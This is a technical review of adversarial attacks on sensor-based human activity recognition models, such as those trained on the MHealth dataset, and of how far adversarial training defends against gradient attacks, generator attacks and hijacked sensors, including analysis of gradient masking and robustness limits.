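# Adversarial training as a defence for sensor-based activity recognition, and its limits

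## How activity recognition works and how it is attacked

Human activity recognition automatically classifies what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting or cycling, from sensor readings. Some systems use sensors on the body, for example in a watch, phone or chest strap, and others use ambient sensors such as radar. A trained model, today often a neural network, assigns a label to each short stretch of the signal. An attacker who can alter the readings can often make the model output a wrong label with changes that are small compared with the signal.

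The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. The developer must choose which attack to train against, and a real attacker may use a different one. Two alternatives matter for sensor systems: the attacker may use a neural network trained beforehand to generate the changes to the inputs, or may control only some of the sensors, such as those on one hacked device. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, combined the two against an activity recognition model and wrote that nobody had yet discussed how well adversarial training defends against such attacks.

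### From raw signal to label

MHealth, a public dataset used in several attack studies, is an example of the data such a model works with. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MHEALTH* (2014), ten volunteers wore devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle while they performed twelve activities outside the laboratory. They spent a minute on each of eight activities (standing, sitting, lying down, walking, climbing stairs, cycling, jogging and running) and repeated four exercises (waist bends, arm raises, knee bends and jumps) twenty times each. The devices took 50 readings a second on 23 channels.

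| Device | Signals | Channels | Values in a 500-reading window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Acceleration (3), electrocardiogram (2) | 5 | 2,500 |
| Left ankle | Acceleration, rotation, magnetic field (3 each) | 9 | 4,500 |
| Right wrist | Acceleration, rotation, magnetic field (3 each) | 9 | 4,500 |
| All | | 23 | 11,500 |

*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) describes how sensor signals are usually turned into an activity label. Software first filters out noise, then cuts the continuous stream into windows of equal length, most often by sliding a frame along the recording. In one design, a program computes statistics for each window and a classifier predicts the activity from them. In the other, a neural network takes the raw window as input and learns during training which patterns to use.

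Banos and colleagues (2015), who recorded MHealth, built a model of the first kind in *Design, implementation and validation of a novel open framework for agile development of mobile health applications*. They cut the acceleration signals into two-second windows, computed each window's mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum, and passed these to a decision tree. On MHealth, the F-score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was at least 0.95 for every activity. Their cross-validation did not split the data by person, so windows from the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. In a live trial with five new volunteers, the model still did well, though it detected only 87% of the jogging.

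Kurniawan and colleagues used the second design. Their model is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network for sequences. It takes a ten-second window of 500 readings on each of the 23 channels, or 11,500 numbers in total, and assigns it one of twelve labels. They trained it on eight people and tested it on the other two, where it recognised between 93% and 100% of the windows of each activity. Comparable models with a single device did worse. The wrist model recognised only 53% of the walking windows, and the chest model only 48% of the standing windows. Combining devices corrects these weaknesses, but each added device can also be hacked.

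Studies differ in window length and in the data they give the model, so an attack result on the MHealth dataset can refer to quite different inputs. Sah and Ghasemzadeh, for example, cut MHealth into windows of 128 readings, kept only the acceleration signals and, for some of their models, reduced each window to 45 statistics.

### Who would want a wrong label

Sah and Ghasemzadeh list health monitoring, patient rehabilitation, athlete assessment and medicine adherence among the uses of activity recognition. In rehabilitation, a therapist could change a treatment because the activity log shows exercises that the patient never did. Kurniawan and colleagues raise the possibility of extortion by an attacker who can degrade a health service and so harm its users.

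The attacker may also be the wearer. If an insurer gave discounts for exercise, a customer would have a reason to make sitting register as running, and would have the device in hand. He could also cheat without an adversarial attack by lending the device to a friend who runs. In fall detection, the wearer is instead the victim, and a missed fall may mean that no help comes. MHealth includes no falls, so attack results on it apply to fall detection only by analogy. All of these are scenarios rather than recorded incidents, although Kurniawan and colleagues cite earlier work that demonstrated an attack on wearable sensors.

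### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as an input with a small, intentionally worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Here, *x* is a window, *y* is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation, the list of changes the attacker adds to *x*. The attacker wants the model to give *x* + δ a label other than *y* while keeping δ small.

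The size of a perturbation δ is most often measured by the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε caps this distance, so an attack may change all 11,500 values, each by up to ε. Two other measures are the L2 distance, which is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L0 distance, which is the number of values changed.

For images, the budget is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice. Sensor data has no such standard, because hardly anyone looks at the raw stream. The channels also have different units (metres per second squared, degrees per second, millivolts), so ε means little until the developer has brought them to a common scale. Suppose an acceleration channel runs from −20 to 20 m/s² and the developer rescales it to between −1 and 1. A budget of 0.1 is then 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity. Sah and Ghasemzadeh, who scaled their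 data to that interval, allowed 0.5 in their experiments on transfer between models, a quarter of the full range. That budget is large, so success rates under it should not be read as rates for subtle changes.

### Gradient attacks

Training a neural network relies on a loss *J*, a number that is large when the output is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells the attacker, for each reading, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

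$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. Suppose three scaled acceleration values are 0.20, −0.50 and 0.90, their gradients are 0.8, −0.03 and −1.4, and the budget is 0.10. The gradients' signs are plus, minus and minus, so the attacked values are 0.30, −0.60 and 0.80. The second value moves as far as the others, although its gradient is close to zero, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign.

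A shift of 0.10 in one reading would rarely change a label, but Goodfellow and colleagues explain why many such shifts together do. In a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, the attack moves the total by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. With ε = 0.1, an average weight of 0.01 and the 11,500 values of an MHealth window, each value contributes only 0.001, but the total moves by 11.5. If the signs of the changes were random and all weights had that size, the changes would mostly cancel out and the total would typically move by about 0.1. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs behave linearly enough to show the same effect, and the success of such a crude attack supports their argument.

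The gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to what happens a full ε away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x'_N + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x'_N, y)\right)\right\}$$

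Clipping moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With α = 0.04, the first reading in the example goes from 0.20 to 0.24 and then 0.28, and a third step to 0.32 is clipped to 0.30. The second reading, whose gradient is near zero, might move to −0.54, where the gradient's sign reverses, and then move back. FGSM would have moved it straight to −0.60, possibly past the most harmful point.

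Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. "Projection" means returning a point to the allowed set, which under an L∞ budget is the same as clipping. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained models using a version that starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from the clean input.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced an attack that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, rather than working within a fixed budget. It minimises the size of δ plus a penalty that disappears once the model outputs that label. The search is slow. In their comparison of penalty functions, they ran up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 settings of the penalty's weight.

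### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label, such as "sitting". For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the gradient formulas with the desired one and subtracts the step, so that the loss for the desired label falls. Targeted attacks are usually harder to carry out without access to the model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh made BIM examples for a neural network on MHealth and tested them on five other types of classifier. These classifiers misclassified between 80% and 86% of the untargeted examples. With "sitting" as the target, the rate ranged from 5% to 72%, depending on the classifier.

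In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can compute gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but can still build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another. Kurniawan and colleagues assume white-box access, arguing that a service may use an openly available model or that an attacker may reconstruct a closed one from its outputs.

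Control of the input is a separate matter from knowledge of the model. FGSM, BIM and the rest were designed for an attacker who can read and change every value. A sensor system often gives him less. Kurniawan and colleagues describe partial control with a vector *B*, the sensor mask, which has a one for every channel the attacker holds and a zero for every other:

$$x' = x + B \circ \delta$$

The symbol ∘ means value-by-value multiplication, so the mask erases all changes outside the hacked device. In the linear example above, an attacker with only the ankle device could move the total by 4.5 instead of 11.5. That may still be enough, and Kurniawan and colleagues changed the output of their MHealth model through the ankle device alone. An attacker who controls only some of the devices can usually read only those devices' data. This is a serious obstacle for gradient attacks, because the gradient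 at the ankle channels depends on what the chest and wrist devices are measuring at that moment.

Attacks also differ in whether they alter the data directly or physically disturb the sensor. A hacked device can transmit any numbers, whereas someone who has to shake or tilt a sensor cannot set each reading precisely. Kurakin and colleagues tested physical attacks on images by printing attacked pictures and photographing them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still caused errors. This result may not carry over to motion sensors, and in the MHealth attacks described here the researchers altered the data directly.

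### Generator-based attacks

A generator-based attack does most of its computation in advance. The attacker trains a neural network, the generator, to take a window and output a perturbation that makes the target model misclassify that window. AdvGAN, the best-known design, adds a second network that learns to tell attacked inputs from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic changes. After training, each new window needs only one pass through the generator, with no gradient computation on the target. This suits a live sensor stream, where a slow search would finish after the window had passed. An attacker who controls only some of the channels can train a generator that takes just those channels as input. Kurniawan and colleagues did this, using estimates for the missing channels during training. A defender cannot assume that these perturbations will resemble the ones FGSM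 or PGD would produce for the same window.

### Measuring a defence

A defended model is evaluated by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. The undefended MHealth network that Sah and Ghasemzadeh attacked had a clean accuracy of 97.2% on test data, but their success rates imply a robust accuracy of 12.9% under FGSM, 3.0% under BIM and zero under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Robust accuracy is therefore meaningful only when reported with the name and budget of the attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that it is also only an upper bound, because someone may always find a stronger attack.

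How the tester made the attacked inputs matters just as much. A static test reuses examples made for another model, while an adaptive test builds them against the defended model itself. Static tests take little effort but can be badly misleading. When Sah and Ghasemzadeh replayed their untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples on the five other MHealth classifiers, these misclassified only between 4% and 39%. The 4% was for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the most similar training examples. That is about its ordinary error rate, even though it had no defence. The examples probably transferred poorly because the attack makes the smallest change that works on the original network, which leaves them just across that network's boundary between two activities, and other models' boundaries lie elsewhere.

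The same thing happens with a real defence. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it with adversarial examples made with seven-step PGD from different sources. The classifier was 87.3% accurate on unaltered photographs.

| Model for which the attack was made | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
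| A separate copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
| The defended model itself | 50.0% |

The last figure fell to 45.8% with twenty steps. These 2017 results are for images, and the exact numbers do not carry over to wearable sensors. Still, a tester who saw only the first row would have concluded that the attack was almost harmless.

Even a standard attack run directly on the defended model may miss its weaknesses. Defensive distillation, a defence from the same period, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and it cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced this drop to very large scores entering the softmax, the network's last step, which converts scores to probabilities. These made the unmodified attack fail even though adversarial examples still existed.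 After Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores down and made two other minor changes, the attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of images. Their later attacks reached 100%. A careful static test would also have shown a problem, because high-confidence examples made for an unprotected network also worked on the distilled one.

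## What adversarial training can protect against in principle

Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023) write in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* that an adversarially trained model is robust only against the attack generated during training and may be vulnerable to new ones. Mądry and colleagues instead describe adversarial training as a way to guarantee robustness against every attack in a stated set. Which description fits a particular model depends on how well the developer searched that set for attacks during training, and on whether the real attack lies inside it.

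### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each input first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

𝒟 is the source of labelled windows, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for example all those that change no value by more than ε. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, so finding it means attacking the model. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to make that worst-case loss as small as possible.

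The worst-case loss in the formula covers every perturbation in 𝒮, whether it comes from PGD, a generator or a random guess. If this loss is low enough on a window, none of them can change the predicted label. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A worst-case value below 0.69 is low enough, because the correct activity then keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation.

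In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum of a large network exactly, so the developer approximates it with an attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the standard loop:

1. Take a training window *x* with its label *y*, and start the perturbation δ at zero or at a random point within the budget.
2. Attack the current model: take *N* gradient steps of size α, as in PGD, and clip δ to the budget ε after each one.
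3. Compute the loss at *x* + δ with the correct label *y*, and adjust θ to lower it.

The loop runs over the whole training set many times and recomputes the perturbations on each pass because the model has changed. With *N* = 1 and a full-size step from zero, the attack is FGSM. With more steps, training takes roughly *N* times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the photograph dataset, each pass took Wong and colleagues 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with a single step.

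Before any real attacker appears, the developer chooses the set 𝒮 through the clipping in step 2, and the method for searching it through the starting point and the gradient steps. For an MHealth model, the obvious choice of 𝒮 applies one cap ε to all 11,500 values of a window. This set does not distinguish between values from different devices.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed while it adjusts the model, although the perturbation depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that a gradient step computed at a true inner maximum also lowers the worst-case loss. They concede that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, and that PGD finds only approximate maxima. Their experiments nonetheless suggest that the method works. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they started PGD from 100,000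 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much worse perturbations than PGD does, though they acknowledge that isolated worse points may exist.

Adversarial training can fail even with a good search for adversarial examples, because the model also needs enough capacity to fit the harder task. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, though they classified digits well after ordinary training. The same failure could affect an activity model small enough to run on a watch.

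### How single-step training goes wrong

In the first results on adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on a mixture of clean and FGSM inputs. The defended network had a slightly higher error rate, 19.6%, on examples made for the original, undefended network. This is surprising because an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who does not.

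*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how this can happen. Training against a single-step attack can reach a low loss in two ways. The model can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget does much harm. Alternatively, its loss surface can become sharply curved close to each input, so that the gradient there no longer points towards the harmful perturbations. This second outcome, called gradient masking, is possible because the attack in step 2 depends on the parameters that step 3 adjusts, so training can weaken the attack instead of making the model resistant to it.

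This result comes from an Inception v3 image classifier that had been through single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack moves each image one step towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, changing each pixel by at most 16/256 of the pixel range. The table gives error rates.

| Attack | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
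|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step on the model's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made for another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The attacks in the second and last rows use the same allowed set, the same total budget and one gradient computation each, and differ only in how they search. The error rate in the second row suggests an almost complete defence, but it more than doubles in the last row, where a random step first moves the input away from the distorted region.

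Wong and colleagues found that the same failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, can happen suddenly, with accuracy under PGD falling to zero partway through training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their FGSM-trained model correctly classified 85.2% of clean images and 0.00% of those attacked with 50-step PGD. Starting each training attack from a random point raised accuracy under attack to 44.0% without lowering clean accuracy, but doubling the step size brought accuracy under attack back to zero.

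The 44.0% result is also the best evidence that "robust only against the training attack" should not be taken literally. That model was trained only on one-step attacks, yet it resisted an attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts nearly as well as the comparable PGD-trained model, which reached 50.7%. Wong and colleagues conclude that a rough search can be enough if the training examples cover the allowed set rather than just its corners. Kurniawan and colleagues cite *Ensemble Adversarial Training* for their statement, but that paper documents a failure of single-step training and does not show that PGD training fails in the same way.

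A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it was no longer enough at a budget of 16/255, where it gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. The paper attributes the benefit of a random start to smaller average perturbations, for which a single gradient is a better guide, rather than to greater variety. In the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

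*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early symptom of catastrophic overfitting: shortly before the collapse, a few of the training attacks lower the loss they are supposed to raise. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network through such a collapse. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data, although it stayed robust to FGSM. Pan saved the network every 100 batches and found that clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% as robustness vanished. Pan also moved the parameters from a running average, which had stayed robust, to their collapsed values. This changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% or more of the robustness. Because the loss differs so little, minimising it creates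 almost no pressure to return to the robust parameters.

Pan's remedy resets the parameters to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out data drops. It prevented the collapse in every run, but only when combined with a modified training loss. With plain FGSM training, the running average eventually drifts too, and the reset fails.

Developers who test an activity model only with the attack used in training may overestimate its robustness. Adding a weak iterative attack may not be enough to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, Pan's network appeared 86% accurate under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke it. These experiments all used images, so they do not show how often the collapse happens with sensor windows and recurrent networks. However, it could happen there too, because the mechanism requires only a model flexible enough to distort its own gradient.

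### Training on attacks made for other models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the attacked inputs using other networks that the developer has already trained and keeps fixed. Because these attacks do not depend on the model being trained, the model cannot weaken them by distorting its own gradients and has to learn to classify these inputs correctly.

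The test used attacks made for networks that had played no part in training. For Inception v3, the worst-case error rate across these attacks was 40.8% with ordinary single-step adversarial training and 33.4% with the ensemble version using three extra networks. For the larger Inception ResNet v2, the rate fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on clean images. However, the error rate on single-step attacks computed directly on the defended Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. The ensemble method is mainly a defence against transferred attacks, as it did not protect against iterative attacks, or attacks with a random first step, when the attacker knew the model.

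A 2017 competition was a less controlled test. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over the submitted attacks on a deliberately easy set of images. Later entries built on this model. The final winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy against some individual attacks was as low as 11.8%, so the average is a poor guide to how well a model withstands an attacker who picks the most damaging attack.

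Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under future attacks, which holds if the new attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the attacks in the training ensemble. Formally, if every training attack hurts model A more than model B, the future attack must do so too, and by a similar amount. The future attack need not stay within the same budget. But there is little reason to expect an attack through one hijacked sensor to meet this condition, since it may do most harm to a model that does well when the changes are spread over all sensors.

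One could also train the defence against a generator network. Tramèr and colleagues mention this option but warn that it may run into a similar problem, because either network can overpower the other. If the classifier learns to disable the generator, the generator is no better as a training attack than one that relies on a disabled gradient.

### A generator inside the budget

Suppose the attacker caps every value in the output of a generator *G* at ε. The perturbation is then one member of the set that the developer trained against, and by the definition of a maximum

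$$J(\theta, x+G(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

A capped generator can only produce perturbations that were already within the attacker's bounds. A model with a low exact worst-case loss on a window is therefore safe from every capped generator on that window, even when the perturbation comes from a neural network and looks nothing like the output of PGD.

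Real training falls short of this in several ways. The first is that the developer only approximates the maximum, and may do it badly. After single-step training, a generator could easily find perturbations that the training attack missed. PGD training should leave far fewer to find if the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues is right. Their conjecture concerns gradient-based attacks, and generators plausibly count among these because training one normally uses gradients of the target model. A generator also has to cover all windows with one set of parameters, whereas PGD searches afresh for each window. On the same windows and with the same budget, a generator should therefore do no better than a well-run PGD attack. This expectation is not a proven result, but experiments with generators on image classifiers have tested it.

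The loss is also only a proxy for whether the label is right. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) points out that a perturbation which maximises the loss need not cause an error. With more than two activities, for example, one perturbation might leave the model with probabilities of 0.40 for walking, which is correct, and 0.30 each for jogging and climbing stairs. The loss is 0.92, but the label is still right. Another perturbation might leave 0.45 for walking and 0.55 for jogging, which gives a lower loss of 0.80 but the wrong label. An exact search for the highest loss would choose the first perturbation and miss the error caused by the second. The problem disappears when the worst-case loss is below 0.69, but in a real model the loss will be higher than that for many windows.

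The third gap is that the objective averages over everyone who might wear the sensors, while training uses windows from only some of them. In the MHealth experiments of Kurniawan and colleagues, the windows came from eight people. A low worst-case loss on those windows does not guarantee a low loss on a ninth person's. Image classifiers show a related weakness even with many more examples. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test inputs declines gradually during training. A generator attack that succeeds on new wearers is therefore not evidence that generators are special. To find out, the tester would have to run PGD on the same people with the same budget.

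Finally, the inequality is guaranteed only if the change to each reading is capped at ε. An attack developer may train the generator with a penalty on large perturbations, but this discourages them without ruling them out. If the output exceeds ε at even a few readings, the perturbation is outside the set and the guarantee does not cover it. The sensor mask *B* does not cap the perturbation either, since it limits which values change but not by how much.

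### Hijacked sensors inside and outside the budget

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) compares attackers by their sets of allowed inputs. One attacker is stronger than another if he can do everything the other can and possibly more. An attacker who may change only the ankle values, each by up to ε, is therefore weaker than one who may change every value by up to ε, because he can make only those changes in the trained set that leave the chest and wrist values unchanged. If he also cannot see the chest and wrist channels, he is weaker still, because he has to choose his changes with less information.

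A hijacked device, however, can transmit any values, so the changes it makes can exceed ε. The possible changes to the ankle data only partly overlap with those covered in training, which stay within ε but can also affect other sensors.

| Attack | Values it can change | Largest change | Inside the set trained with ε everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on all sensors | All | ε | Yes |
| Capped generator on all sensors | All | ε | Yes |
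| Capped generator on the ankle | Ankle | ε | Yes, and weaker than the full attack |
| Hijacked ankle without a cap | Ankle | Full sensor range | No |

A linear model illustrates the difference. Suppose it chooses between two activities and, for one window, its score favours the correct one by a margin of 2. As in the earlier linear example, changing every value by up to ε can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose this sum is 10, with the ankle sensors' weights contributing 4.

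- A change of 0.1 at every value costs 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. A margin of 1.0 remains, and the attack fails.
- A change of 0.1 at the ankle alone costs 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so it fails by more.
- A change of 0.6 at the ankle alone costs 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The margin becomes −0.4 and the label changes.

The model is provably robust on this window to every change within the budget of 0.1, but one device defeats it. The required change of 0.6 is not extreme. It equals 12 m/s², a little more than gravity, on the scale used earlier, where −1 to 1 stands for −20 to 20 m/s².

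More training with the same budget would not correct this. For logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, FGSM finds the exact worst case, and adversarial training minimises

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\right)$$

where *m* is the margin and ‖*w*‖₁ the sum of the absolute weights. Only the total appears in the formula, and its distribution over the devices does not. A second model with the same margin and the same total of 10, but with 9 on the ankle, would have exactly the same training loss. The ankle attack would cost it 5.4 instead of 2.4. A third, with 1 on the ankle, would lose only 0.6 and keep its label. Training with a uniform budget has no preference among the three. This is also a case where the condition in the ensemble bound fails, as the models tie under the training attack and differ sharply under the new one.

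The developer could raise the budget to 0.6 everywhere. To withstand changes of that size, the model would have to keep its margin of 2 while reducing the total of its weights to below 3.3, a third of its present value. Training against changes of 0.6 on the ankle alone would require only the ankle's share of the weights to fall below 3.3. This is far easier to achieve, but it protects only against this one attack, which the developer has to anticipate. To cover several devices, the developer can train against the worst of several such sets of changes, which takes more computation.

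Neural networks are nonlinear, and their robustness sometimes extends beyond the perturbations they were trained on. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ changes also resisted quite large L2 perturbations, at least those that PGD found. Its accuracy dropped sharply, however, soon after L∞ changes exceeded the trained budget of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues tested the same model on digits rotated by 20 degrees. It misclassified less than 5% of them without an attack, but an iterative attack on the rotated digits reduced its accuracy to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50%. A flipped pixel is a fair analogue of a hijacked sensor reading, since it changes one value by nearly the whole range, but this test does not isolate its effect from those of the rotation and the iterative attack.

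### The ceiling set by the remaining sensors

If the attacker can change the inputs enough, no training method helps. Mądry and colleagues make this point about a published result on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. A similar argument gives an upper limit for models with a hijacked device.

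Suppose the attacker controls a known risk group, such as all the ankle sensors, and can set its readings to any value in their range. Let him do something very simple: he replaces the ankle readings in every window with the same fixed recording. The model's answer now depends only on the chest and wrist, because the rest of its input never varies. Whatever the model is, it has become a classifier on the remaining sensors, and it cannot be more accurate than the best such classifier. The worst attack is at least as harmful as this one. Therefore

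$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \max_{g}\; P\left(g(x_{\text{rest}})=y\right)$$

where *x*<sub>rest</sub> is the window without the ankle readings and *g* ranges over all classifiers that use only those. The attacker needs no gradients, no knowledge of the model and no view of the other sensors. He needs only one recording that the system will accept in every window. The limit is also attainable when the group is known, since the defender can ignore the ankle and use the best *g* directly.

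For two equally common activities, the limit is a special case of a theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues. They call two inputs indistinguishable if the attacker can turn both into the same input. If the two come from different classes, any classifier under attack gets at most one of them right. The share of the two classes that can be matched into such pairs determines the lowest error any classifier can reach. When the attacker fully controls the ankle sensor, two windows are indistinguishable exactly when their chest and wrist readings agree, so the minimum error is that of the best classifier using only the chest and wrist. The argument with the fixed recording also covers twelve activities.

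Reaching the limit can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose standing and cycling are equally common, and the chest and wrist sensors distinguish them in 60% of windows but give identical readings for both in the other 40%. A model that uses the ankle sensor in these unclear windows is 100% accurate without an attack. An attacker who sends the other activity's ankle readings makes it wrong in every unclear window, which lowers its accuracy to 60%. A second model ignores the ankle sensor and answers "standing" in every unclear window. It is 80% accurate with or without the attack, and no model can do better under this attack. The better choice depends on how likely a hijacking is. Bhagoji and colleagues prove a similar conflict between clean and robust accuracy for Gaussian data.

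The ceiling for real activities has to be measured. One way to approach this is through criticality, which rates how hard two activities are to tell apart without a given risk group. Training a model without the ankle data gives an estimate, but a poor result may reflect the model rather than the sensors. Adversarial training also may not get close to the ceiling. When Bhagoji and colleagues compared robustly trained image classifiers with their theoretical optimum, the gap widened as the attack budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10.

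So far the defender has known which group of sensors the attacker controls. Kurniawan and colleagues (2023) assume only that the defender knows which sensors share a risk, because they sit on the same device or are of the same type, and not which group has been compromised. This can make defence much harder. Suppose two devices can each identify the activity perfectly on their own. A defender who knows which one is compromised can rely on the other and still reach 100% accuracy. But if the defender doesn't know, and the ankle device indicates cycling while the wrist device indicates standing, either could be wrong, and no classifier can guarantee more than 50% accuracy.

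A third perfect device would solve the problem by majority vote. MHealth has three devices, but individually they are far from perfect. The wrist model in the 2022 experiments recognised only 53% of walking windows. If an attacker hijacked the chest or ankle device and made it vote for another activity, a vote among single-device models would produce a correct majority for at most 53% of those windows.

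## Adversarial training tested on body-worn sensor models

Few experiments show how much adversarial training protects a real activity model. In an early, direct test on body-worn sensors, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019, *Adar*) attacked two activity models and then retrained one of them on attacked data. Their later work measures how well attacks transfer to other people and body positions, but only against undefended models. None of these experiments tests an adversarially trained activity model against a generator or a single hijacked device, so they provide only indirect evidence on both questions.

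### Adversarial training on summary statistics

Sah describes the set-up in *Adar*, a blog post about the same work. Thirty people performed six activities while an accelerometer and a gyroscope each took 50 readings a second on three axes. Software cut the signals into windows of 2.56 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half, and computed 561 statistics from every window. One neural network classified the windows from these statistics. The other worked on the raw readings and was a convolutional network, which slides small filters along a signal to find patterns.

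The attacker had full knowledge of each network and used FGSM, BIM and a one-step method that moves the input towards a chosen label. These simple attacks cut the statistics network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% and the convolutional network's from 93.1% to 16.8%. Sah asks whether convolutional networks are therefore the better choice for activity recognition. The comparison is weak because the attacker changes statistics for the first network and sensor readings for the second, and the same ε does not represent an equivalent change in both.

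Sah and Ghasemzadeh then adversarially trained the statistics network. Its robustness on adversarial examples rose by 49.1% "in the worst case", and its accuracy on clean windows fell by 13.2%. These figures seem more likely to be percentage points than relative changes, because a relative rise of 49.1% would lift robust accuracy only from 3.4% to 5.1%, which would hardly count as a defence. If they are percentage points and start from the accuracies above, the defended network classified about 82% of clean windows and about 52% of attacked windows correctly.

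Even on that reading, the defence is expensive. With a new window every 1.28 seconds, a loss of 13.2 points means about 370 additional wrong labels per hour while nobody is attacking. Suppose an attacker alters a share *p* of the windows. The defended network makes fewer errors overall only if

$$49.1\,p > 13.2\,(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.21$$

The undefended network would be more accurate on average for an activity log that attackers rarely touch. But average accuracy is the wrong measure if an attacker can choose when to attack. In fall detection, for example, missing one fall matters more than confusing walking with climbing stairs hundreds of times.

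The two figures also don't show how hard the test was. If Sah and Ghasemzadeh reused the examples they had made for the original network, the test was static and the gain could be greatly overstated, as it was in the CIFAR-10 experiments. If they attacked the defended network with FGSM alone, gradient masking could have produced the same gain. The 52% figure would be a useful guide to how the network would fare against a capped generator only if it came from a strong iterative attack on the defended network.

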